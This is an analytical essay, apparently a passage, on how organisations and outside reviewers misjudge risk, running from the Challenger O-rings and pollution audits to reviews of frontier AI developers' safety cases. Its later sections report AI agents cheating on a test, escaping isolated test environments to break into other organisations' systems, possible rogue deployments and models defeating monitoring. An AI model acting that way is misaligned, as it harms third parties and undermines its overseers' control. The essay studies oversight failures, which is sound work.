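Once engineers had a plausible explanation for the Shuttle's eroded O-rings and tests that suggested a safety margin, they accepted the damage as a tolerable risk through the normal review process. The next Shuttle's safe return seemed to confirm their decision. When slightly worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

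Suppose a team will accept damage up to 20% greater than the worst it has accepted before. Ten increases of 20%, each of which seems cautious, would leave it accepting about six times as much damage as it did at first. This can happen without anyone hoping for a good result or ignoring an alarming one.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the recommendation. In Vaughan's account, the officials were applying their usual standards of proof for engineering arguments. Those standards were seriously flawed because they required the engineers to prove that the launch was dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the system is safe.

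This explanation is an alternative to wishful thinking, but it is partly compatible with an illusion of control. NASA's staff did come to believe that they understood the damage and could keep it within limits, and Vaughan explains how ordinary work could produce that belief. Kroll and colleagues similarly emphasise the social, organisational and economic conditions that hid the danger, and describe the result as a false sense of control.

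The two theories make different predictions. If wishful thinking is the cause, people who would suffer most from a delay should be the most willing to accept the damage. If Vaughan is right, people with nothing to gain should also accept it if they took part in the earlier decisions. A newcomer should be more alarmed than they are. Someone who remembers the original limits might also be alarmed, so a reviewer could ask for a list of every time the organisation relaxed a limit and compare today's limit with the first.

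Her explanation seems to fit the Nimrod accident. In a 2013 speech, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave listed organisational changes and funding cuts among the events that led to the accident, and he regarded the acceptance of earlier fuel leaks as a normalisation of deviance. Her explanation also fits one detail of the 737 MAX. Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees without raising the hazard classification.

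*Titan* fits Vaughan's account less well. OceanGate dived again after the bang, which looks like normalisation, but it had little like the elaborate reviews she described at NASA. Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report* quotes the Coast Guard's finding that Rush had "full control" over engineering decisions. The engineer who refused to approve the 2019 expedition had helped design the hull, so his part in the earlier decisions had not made him accept the crack.

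### Why inquiries can mislead

Because inquiries examine only failures, they can blame an accident on a belief that had nothing to do with it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 operators assume that their equipment is "safe anyway", and the assumption makes no difference to the risk. If ten of the 1,000 have accidents, inquiries will find the assumption in about six cases and may blame it for all six. To learn whether it matters, investigators would also need to question operators who haven't had an accident. Kroll and colleagues say that organisations often systematically underestimate risk, but the disasters they describe can't show how often this happens.

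According to the NTSB, nine other submersibles in service could dive deeper than 4,000 metres, and all of them had a classification society's approval or met a military standard. This makes OceanGate's decision to operate *Titan* without either look very unusual. But *Titan* also had an unusual hull, a carbon-fibre cylinder, when most deep-diving submersibles have a sphere of steel or titanium. Comparing *Titan* with the other nine therefore can't show how much of its extra risk came from the lack of outside checks and how much from the material, although a classification society might well have rejected the material.

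Investigators also know the outcome, which makes some warnings look clearer than they were. In 2021 *Titan*'s front dome fell off on the deck of its support ship because the crew had secured it with only four of its 18 bolts. In 2022 the submersible's batteries ran out and its passengers had to spend the night aboard. Staff on the final expedition thought the small boats carrying people to and from *Titan* were the greatest danger. Anyone looking for the most serious problem in 2022 would have had several to choose from, and the bang stands out partly because we know the hull later collapsed.

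Evidence from before the accident is less open to the objection of hindsight. The industry's letter, the crushed models and the flaws in the first hull all dated from years before *Titan* was lost. Nobody needed to know the outcome to see that OceanGate had changed its manufacturing method without testing the result to destruction.

Even with documents and witnesses, investigators often can't tell whether belief or incentive led a company to accept a risk, because both usually favour the same decision. Boeing's engineers had reasons to think that pilots would cope, and their employer would have lost money if they had concluded otherwise. OceanGate saved money by dropping classification, and Rush also seems to have thought it unnecessary. Cases where belief and incentive conflict are the most informative, such as an executive who understates a risk to customers but refuses to take it himself.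 Rush took the risk himself when he boarded *Titan*. OceanGate's first director of engineering refused to dive in the submersible he had designed, but he told investigators that this was because he didn't trust the people who operated it.

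## Whether reviewers correct the estimates

The accident inquiries found that reviewers had failed for different reasons. QinetiQ could have read the Nimrod's safety reports but didn't. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it left much of the certification work to Boeing employees and knew too little about MCAS to check it. Members of the submersible industry who signed a letter about OceanGate's approach didn't depend on the company for their jobs but had no power to stop its dives.

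Four properties of a reviewer may therefore matter: lack of control over the system, financial independence from the company that built it, access to the evidence, and the power to act on it. A reviewer can have any of these without the others, and some have much more experimental support than others.

### Predicting when someone else will finish

If feeling in control makes people optimistic, someone with no control over a task should be less optimistic about it. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, compared students' predictions of when they would finish a computer assignment with predictions by other students ("observers"). Three observers made a prediction for each of 41 students.

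The students expected to finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. The observers expected them to take 8.5. If the predictions had been unbiased best guesses, about half the students should have finished within the predicted time. Only 29% finished within their own prediction, while 68% finished within an observer's. So the students were too optimistic, and the observers were too pessimistic by a slightly larger margin. The observers were also no more accurate, since their predictions were wrong by 2.7 days on average and the students' by 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

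Averaging each student's prediction with an observer's would have given a mean of 7.0 days, which is close to the truth. But this would have worked only because the two errors happened to be similar in size, and a reviewer of a new kind of system can't count on that.

Lack of control may also not be why the observers were more cautious. They didn't know the students' other commitments, and they gained nothing if a student finished early. Almost half of them mentioned the student's past performance when explaining their prediction, but only one of the 41 students did. The observers were also about four times as likely as the students to mention problems that might arise. Horswill and McKenna's study is better evidence about control. Drivers accepted less risk when they imagined being passengers, and the researchers changed only whether they imagined driving or being a passenger.

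Later work suggests that a change of perspective can affect predictions even when control stays the same. According to a course blog at Colby College, Roger Buehler and others found in 2012 that people who pictured a task as if someone else were doing it considered more possible setbacks. The blog doesn't report whether their predictions became more accurate. If the finding is right, a company could get some of the benefit of an outside reviewer by asking its own staff to imagine that a competitor had built the system.

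*Backward planning* notes in its review of earlier research that people in many settings underestimate how long their own work will take. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul equipment in power stations. But a completion time is very different from the probability of an accident. An engineer learns within weeks that an overhaul is late and can work faster to meet the date, but one who puts the risk of an accident at 1 in 10,000 when it is 1 in 1,000 may never find out. Errors in risk estimates can also be much larger. The students took about 24% longer than they predicted, while NASA management's figure for the Shuttle's risk was too low by a factor of hundreds at least.

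### Less biased is not the same as more accurate

In another of the experiments, some students first described when they usually finished assignments, then wrote a scenario in which the new assignment went the way the earlier ones had. Their optimism disappeared, but the average size of their errors didn't fall. They were now as likely to overestimate the time as to underestimate it.

A reviewer can remove the bias from a company's risk estimates without making them more accurate. Suppose the company underestimates every risk by a factor of three, while the reviewer overestimates half of the risks by a factor of three and underestimates the other half by the same factor. The reviewer's estimates have no overall bias, but each is as far off as the company's. They are arguably less useful than the company's, because anyone who knew about the company's error could correct its estimates by multiplying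 them by three.

Biased predictions can still be very informative. Buehler and colleagues asked 37 students when they would hand in their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. Even so, the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. A supervisor who multiplied every prediction by 1.6 would have done much better than one who ignored the students and predicted 55 days for everyone. A reviewer can correct a company's estimates in a similar way using a record of its past errors, but has to guess the factor without one.

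### Auditors whom the plant chose and paid

In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, inspectors reported far too little of a factory's pollution when the factory was paying them, even though they visited only a few times a year and had no control over the pollution.

Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants in 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. About half kept the existing system, and the rest had new rules for two years:

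- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. The researchers found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the re-checks.

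Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but too many readings were still just below the limit.

Six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new rules than among those under the old system. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The proportion of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old system explain part of the difference in average pollution. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

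The auditors under the old system probably weren't under an illusion of control. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported readings they never took. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about what reviewers report, but much weaker evidence about what they believe.

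### Which change made the difference?

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all of them, so the experiment can't show how much each rule contributed. If a regulator adopted only central payment, false reports might fall by nearly as much as they did in Gujarat, or hardly at all.

The parts probably also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditor, auditors would get more work by being lenient, even if a central fund paid them. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings, or secretly return some of the money to the plant. And random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for measurements.

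In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. A given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

The bonus for accuracy may have had an effect of its own, since the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But the bonus was not randomly assigned, and this estimate is valid only if nothing else changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the re-checks improved accuracy, because audit firms that recently had a reading re-checked at a plant under the old system then reported more accurately at such plants.

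Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

A safety regulator can copy only part of this. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can re-measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident. A regulator could still re-check the evidence behind the figure. Suppose a reviewer has approved 50 test results, five of which are false. If the regulator repeats ten tests chosen at random, it has a 69% chance of including at least one of the false results. This would discourage careless or dishonest review of the tests, but wouldn't reveal a hazard that nobody thought to test for.

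### How auditors come to share the client's view

Most reviewers don't invent data, but even one who sincerely tries to be impartial may favour the client. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), a theoretical paper about financial auditors, calls this moral seduction. Pressure to reach convenient conclusions builds up gradually, so most professionals don't notice its effect and think outsiders exaggerate the problem.

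Suppose an auditor accepts a slightly doubtful figure one year. If the client presents a worse one the next year, the auditor must explain why the earlier figure was acceptable in order to object. After several years, the auditor may have approved figures that a newcomer would reject immediately. This resembles Vaughan's account of the Shuttle's O-rings, except that here the standards that slip are those of the auditor, who was supposed to catch the problem.

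Unconscious bias doesn't explain every bad audit. Moore and colleagues mention that US regulators found the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had conspired to hide accurate data about its client Waste Management, which had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion. But if most bias is unconscious, asking auditors whether they feel independent is nearly useless, and punishing dishonesty won't deter people who think they are honest. Disclosing a conflict of interest may not help either, because according to Martin's summary of *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), investors can't accurately allow for the conflict, and disclosing it could make the auditor more biased.

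*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found in experiments that affiliation with an interested party easily influenced people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public statements, which suggests that they believed what they said. The bias therefore looks like a mistaken belief rather than a strategic misstatement, under the test used earlier to distinguish the theories of the firm.

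Koch and Salterio found a similar pattern among experienced professionals. They gave 144 German auditors one of several versions of a case that contained errors and difficult judgements, Newswise reports. Auditors who felt more affinity for the client proposed smaller corrections to its accounts. The researchers measured this affinity rather than assigning it, so lenient auditors may simply get on better with clients. But they did vary the pressure on the auditors. Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* quotes their finding that pressure from either the client or the auditor's own firm reduced scrutiny of relatively aggressive accounting. A reviewer's employer can therefore weaken a review even without pressure from the client.

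These results seem to conflict with those from Gujarat, where the same audit firms became much more accurate when the rules changed. *A Review of Experimental and Archival Conflicts-of-Interest Research in Auditing* (Nelson, 2010) describes auditors as weighing their incentives, which fits Gujarat well. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) argues from psychological research that auditors cannot be impartial under the existing arrangements, but the Gujarat reform changed those arrangements. It gave auditors a reason to be accurate and stopped the plants from choosing them, whereas the people in the laboratory remained affiliated with one side.

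The type of judgement probably matters too. A pollution auditor who writes down a number different from the instrument's reading knows it is false. A financial auditor has to decide whether an estimate is reasonable, which leaves more room for sincere bias. Reviewing a safety case is usually more like financial auditing, because whether tests are thorough enough or operators would respond in time is often a matter of opinion. Rewards for accuracy may therefore work less well for safety reviewers than they did in Gujarat, and it may be more important that the company doesn't choose its reviewer.

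### Access to evidence

More evidence doesn't always make a reviewer more accurate. Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict how many days a student would take to finish an assignment. Some saw the student's thoughts and plans, some saw the student's record on earlier assignments, and some saw both. Those who saw only the thoughts and plans predicted 8.0 days on average, and the other two groups averaged 8.7 and 8.8. But the average error was between 2.6 and 2.8 days in all three groups.

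This is a weak test of access, since all the observers knew the deadline and the student's own prediction, which may have been the most useful facts. But it suggests that a reviewer who sees only the company's safety document, like the observers who saw only the plans, may be slightly too ready to believe that things will go as the company expects.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes what reviewers can learn from different kinds of access. Reviewers who only read documents can find gaps in the reasoning, but the documents describe a system as its designers intended it, which may not be how it works under stress. Reviewers who repeat the developer's tests can find mistakes in how the developer ran them, and those who design their own tests can find problems that the developer's methods would miss. This seems right, but the Forum's members decide how much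 access to give reviewers, and the Forum doesn't present experiments that compare the kinds of review.

Reviewers' instructions may matter as much as their access. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, argue that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, so people inside and outside the company should be explicitly assigned to find flaws in the safety case. They don't test this proposal, but it would address Leveson's worry about confirmation bias.

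They also show why small disagreements between reviewers can matter. In a fragment of a safety case with seven independent parts, all of which had to be true, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part to be 95% confident in the conclusion. A reviewer who was 98% confident in each part would be only 87% confident in the conclusion, and so would think it more than twice as likely to be wrong as they did.

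Barrett and colleagues suggest using a panel of language models to estimate such probabilities, because other people could reproduce the result. But the models could all make the same mistake, and repeating the procedure would then reproduce that mistake.

Human reviewers may agree poorly with each other. In the study of computer assignments, the predictions of the three observers who judged the same student were almost uncorrelated, presumably after allowing for the deadline, which strongly affected everyone's predictions. The observers had different information, which may explain some of the disagreement.

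When reviewers work separately, the overlap between their findings can also help estimate how many problems remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 genuine defeaters in a safety case, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defeaters. If all defeaters are equally easy to find, she probably found about half of the total, which would then be around 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are missing. The true number missing is likely to be higher, because both reviewers will tend to notice the obvious defeaters.

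A more direct method is to plant errors. If a reviewer finds six out of ten, she may be missing about 40% of similar genuine errors, although with only ten to find, her real success rate could be from about 26% to 88%.

It also matters when the reviewer sees the company's own estimate. People often stay too close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. The observers' predictions correlated at around 0.6 with the students' own, but this doesn't show anchoring, because none of the observers predicted without seeing the student's figure, and both groups were responding to the same deadlines. To test for anchoring, researchers could show the company's figure to a random half of the reviewers. Suppose those who saw a figure of 1 in 10,000 gave an average estimate of 1 in 5,000, and the others gave 1 in 500. The company's figure would have influenced the reviewers, but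 it might have made them more accurate, since the company may know something they don't. Asking reviewers to write down an estimate before they see the company's, and then to explain any change, would at least preserve a record of their independent opinion.

### Power to act

An accurate review is of little use if nobody acts on it. In Gujarat the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but it used these powers mainly against the worst polluters. It took one of these steps, or threatened closure, in more than 70% of cases where a plant's reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. This would explain why only the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution when the auditors' reports became more truthful.

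The experiment doesn't prove that the penalties were necessary, because the same regulator had the same powers over both groups of plants. To test that, researchers would have to give some plants accurate audits with no threat of punishment. Some firms might respond even then, for example because their managers hadn't known how much they were polluting.

Giving reviewers power can also make estimates less honest. Plants had a reason to want false readings only because the regulator could punish them for true ones. Institutes such as METR review some AI developers' risk assessments but can't stop a release, so developers have less reason to hide evidence from them, but also less reason to change their plans after an unfavourable review.

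A single reviewer may not need all four properties. None of the people who checked the plants in Gujarat controlled the pollution. The auditors had access to the evidence, the central fund removed their financial dependence on the plants, and the regulator had the power to act. The new rules also included a check on the reviewers themselves, which none of the four properties provides.

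## Risk assessments by frontier AI developers

Outsiders can check whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion about risk and whether its safeguards worked as it expected, but they can't measure the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. Outside reviewers have examined evidence from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several incidents in 2026 tested safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI.

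### Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. They reasoned that to cause such harm it would need situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) and would have to match the most skilled humans at acting unnoticed. Their tests suggested that it didn't have both abilities.

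Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week on this safety case for three months, and they describe the work in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers' most important objection concerns stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so an AI model under similar oversight would need the same skill to cause such harm. The safety case listed "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this premise. The reviewers found no worked examples, case studies or formal threat models, only a short paragraph saying that oversight had been good enough in the past.

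They offered two counter-examples, neither of which required stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases somebody could change a critical system, and the ordinary checks failed.

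CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. The safety case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. DeepMind could reply that it has elsewhere reserved the term for incidents that significantly harm humanity, which might exclude both examples. It could also reply that both were accidents, whereas the safety case is about deliberate harm. That reply seems weaker, because checks that miss an accidental error may miss a deliberate one too.

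If severe harm doesn't require stealth, showing that a model lacks stealth can't rule out severe harm. The reviewers also thought that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked stealth and situational awareness on the tasks tested, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in real use.

The scope of the safety case was also unclear. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Developers are likely to keep increasing situational awareness because it makes a product more useful, so the reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what behaviour would show that the safety case no longer held.

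None of this shows that DeepMind underestimated the risk. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it only as research. They gave confirmation bias as a reason for outside review but didn't measure it. They also set out to show that the model was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, so the number of faults they found partly reflects how hard they looked.

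To measure the bias, researchers could give the same test results to DeepMind's staff and an outside team, and ask each group to write a safety case. Reviewers could then count the unsupported premises in each case without knowing who wrote it.

### Agreement about sabotage

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in California that tests AI models, has had much more access to Anthropic's evidence than the six reviewers had to DeepMind's. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

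An earlier version of that review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, because Anthropic had dealt with many of them. This suggests that the review improved the report. But the numbers would also fall if reviewers gradually adopted the company's point of view, as the theory of moral seduction predicts. Outsiders need to see the earlier versions to tell which explanation is right. In 2026, METR began publishing separate reviews of Anthropic's original and revised reports.

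Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* reached the same conclusion with more reservations. METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. METR's reasons were that the model might recognise that it was being tested, and that the tests had missed some mild misbehaviour that appeared elsewhere.

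Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments, on the model's ability to do suspicious tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities. How much this evidence lowers a risk depends on how likely the problem was to appear in that time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is far more capable than its tests suggest, and that users would discover this within a few weeks 80% of the time. If they don't discover it, the chance falls to about 2%. If there is instead a 10% chance that the model has hidden goals, and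 these would become apparent within the same period in only 5% of cases, the chance falls only to 9.5%.

This evidence also came too late to help Anthropic decide whether to release the model. A developer could gather such evidence before a full release by starting with a small number of users, though a small group would be less likely to discover a rare problem.

### A conclusion without enough evidence

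METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 and less capable models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, but agreed with it because of other evidence. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

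Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests for them to reveal its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

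Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic followed up selectively with these employees, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

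Following up only on answers in one direction can bias a survey, even if nobody is pressured to change their answer. For example, six of the 16 might believe that the model meets the threshold, but three of them misread the question and answer "unlikely". Two of the other ten might also misread it and give a high answer, making five high answers in total. Questioning only those five people would correct two mistakes and leave three high answers, half the true number.

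The original and updated versions of METR's review differ mainly over one of the five employees, who never directly answered the question about the threshold. Anthropic counted this person as saying that the model didn't meet it. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in the original but removed it from the update because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR found the evidence inadequate in both versions. The difference between 15 and 16 people answering "unlikely" matters little because the word covers any probability up to 50%.

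The survey's introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a threshold in its safety policy. The table containing the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. If so, the published claim could have been too confident even if employees' private estimates were accurate.

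### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR had also objected in May that a model could greatly accelerate AI research without fully replacing researchers. By autumn this seemed to be happening. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

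Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). METR concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

The figures are closer than they look. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. METR had access to non-public data, so its criticism may be right, but outsiders can't easily check it. Anthropic removed from the November assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

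Anthropic's other estimates were also somewhat lower than METR's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model. In the card for Haiku 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.7. METR estimated 1.9 from benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

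METR said its figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. When progress is accelerating, leaving out the newest models makes it look slower, whether or not anyone feels in control or wants to mislead the public.

Independent forecasters weren't necessarily more accurate. Mowshowitz writes that before the assessment, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

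Anthropic's employees may have overestimated how much its most capable internal model helps them. In informal polls, those using the model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence about the company as a whole. If Anthropic had used these answers directly in a risk report, automated research would have looked more dangerous than it did in METR's data. Developers can overestimate a dangerous ability when the same ability makes their work more impressive.

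Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood under the policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

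### What agents could do inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR asked whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

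This makes it harder to be completely confident in a company's control over its agents. The risk of catastrophe could still be very low, since a company might quickly find and stop a small rogue deployment.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its process. Companies could redact information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. If eight companies joined a review on these terms, three had serious problems and two of those three withdrew, readers would see serious problems at one of six companies.

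### Test environments that were not isolated

In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Anthropic's models reached the internet from environments that the company had meant to seal off, then entered other organisations' systems.

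OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, too late for an off switch to stop them. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed incidents that went back to April.

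Anthropic had earlier argued that Opus 4.6's limitations, combined with safeguards such as security and monitoring, would make it very difficult for the model to take ambitious harmful actions. METR agreed but found significant issues with the reasoning. The 2026 incidents involved later models, and a break-in during a test may not count as ambitious, so they don't directly contradict this claim. However, they show that it was wrong to assume nothing the models did in those tests could affect anyone else.

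Before the incidents, Anthropic had also corrected one of its claims about monitoring. The claim appeared in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assessed the model Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing the report in April, the company clarified that the people who tried to defeat its monitoring system had tested one key component, not the whole system. A component can pass such a test even if another part of the system doesn't work.

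### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

The August risk report disclosed a different failure. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. The same fault stopped Anthropic's systems from logging dangerous messages, so staff could not have noticed the problem from the logs.

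Anthropic later used one of its models to search the exchanges for harmful biological content. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that did not come from Anthropic's own teams or from safety tests and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Even a small gap like this can account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose the filters stop 99% of the dangerous requests they check, but 5% of all dangerous requests arrive through a platform where the filters are off. Then only about 94% of all dangerous requests are stopped, and about six times as many get through as the company would expect. The company has judged the filters correctly but underestimates the risk because it wrongly believes they are running everywhere.

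Anthropic's February report didn't cover the feedback platforms. An assessment can omit a hazard without anyone underestimating it, as with the risks that IBM's developers thought were other teams' responsibility. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

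### How Anthropic changed its ratings

In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. But it said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that the new rating reflected its uncertainty.

This can make sense. A company might have an argument that the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, and think the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. If it is 99% sure of the argument, the overall risk is about 1 in 9,000. If the incidents reduce its confidence to 90%, the overall risk rises to about 1 in 1,000, even though the argument still gives the same figure. But Anthropic rates risk in words, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

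Ratings from different reports are also hard to compare when the thresholds change. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people making them, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but it resembles NASA's decision to count a turbine blade as failed only when it had broken completely.

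Anthropic had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the draft, with access to internal documents and messages. The review, which took 24 minutes, described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and mentioned that senior staff had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The model had more access than most outside reviewers, but it was not independent.

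Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. METR later examined the public version and a private one as part of its work on the pace of research.

### What the incidents can show about the risk

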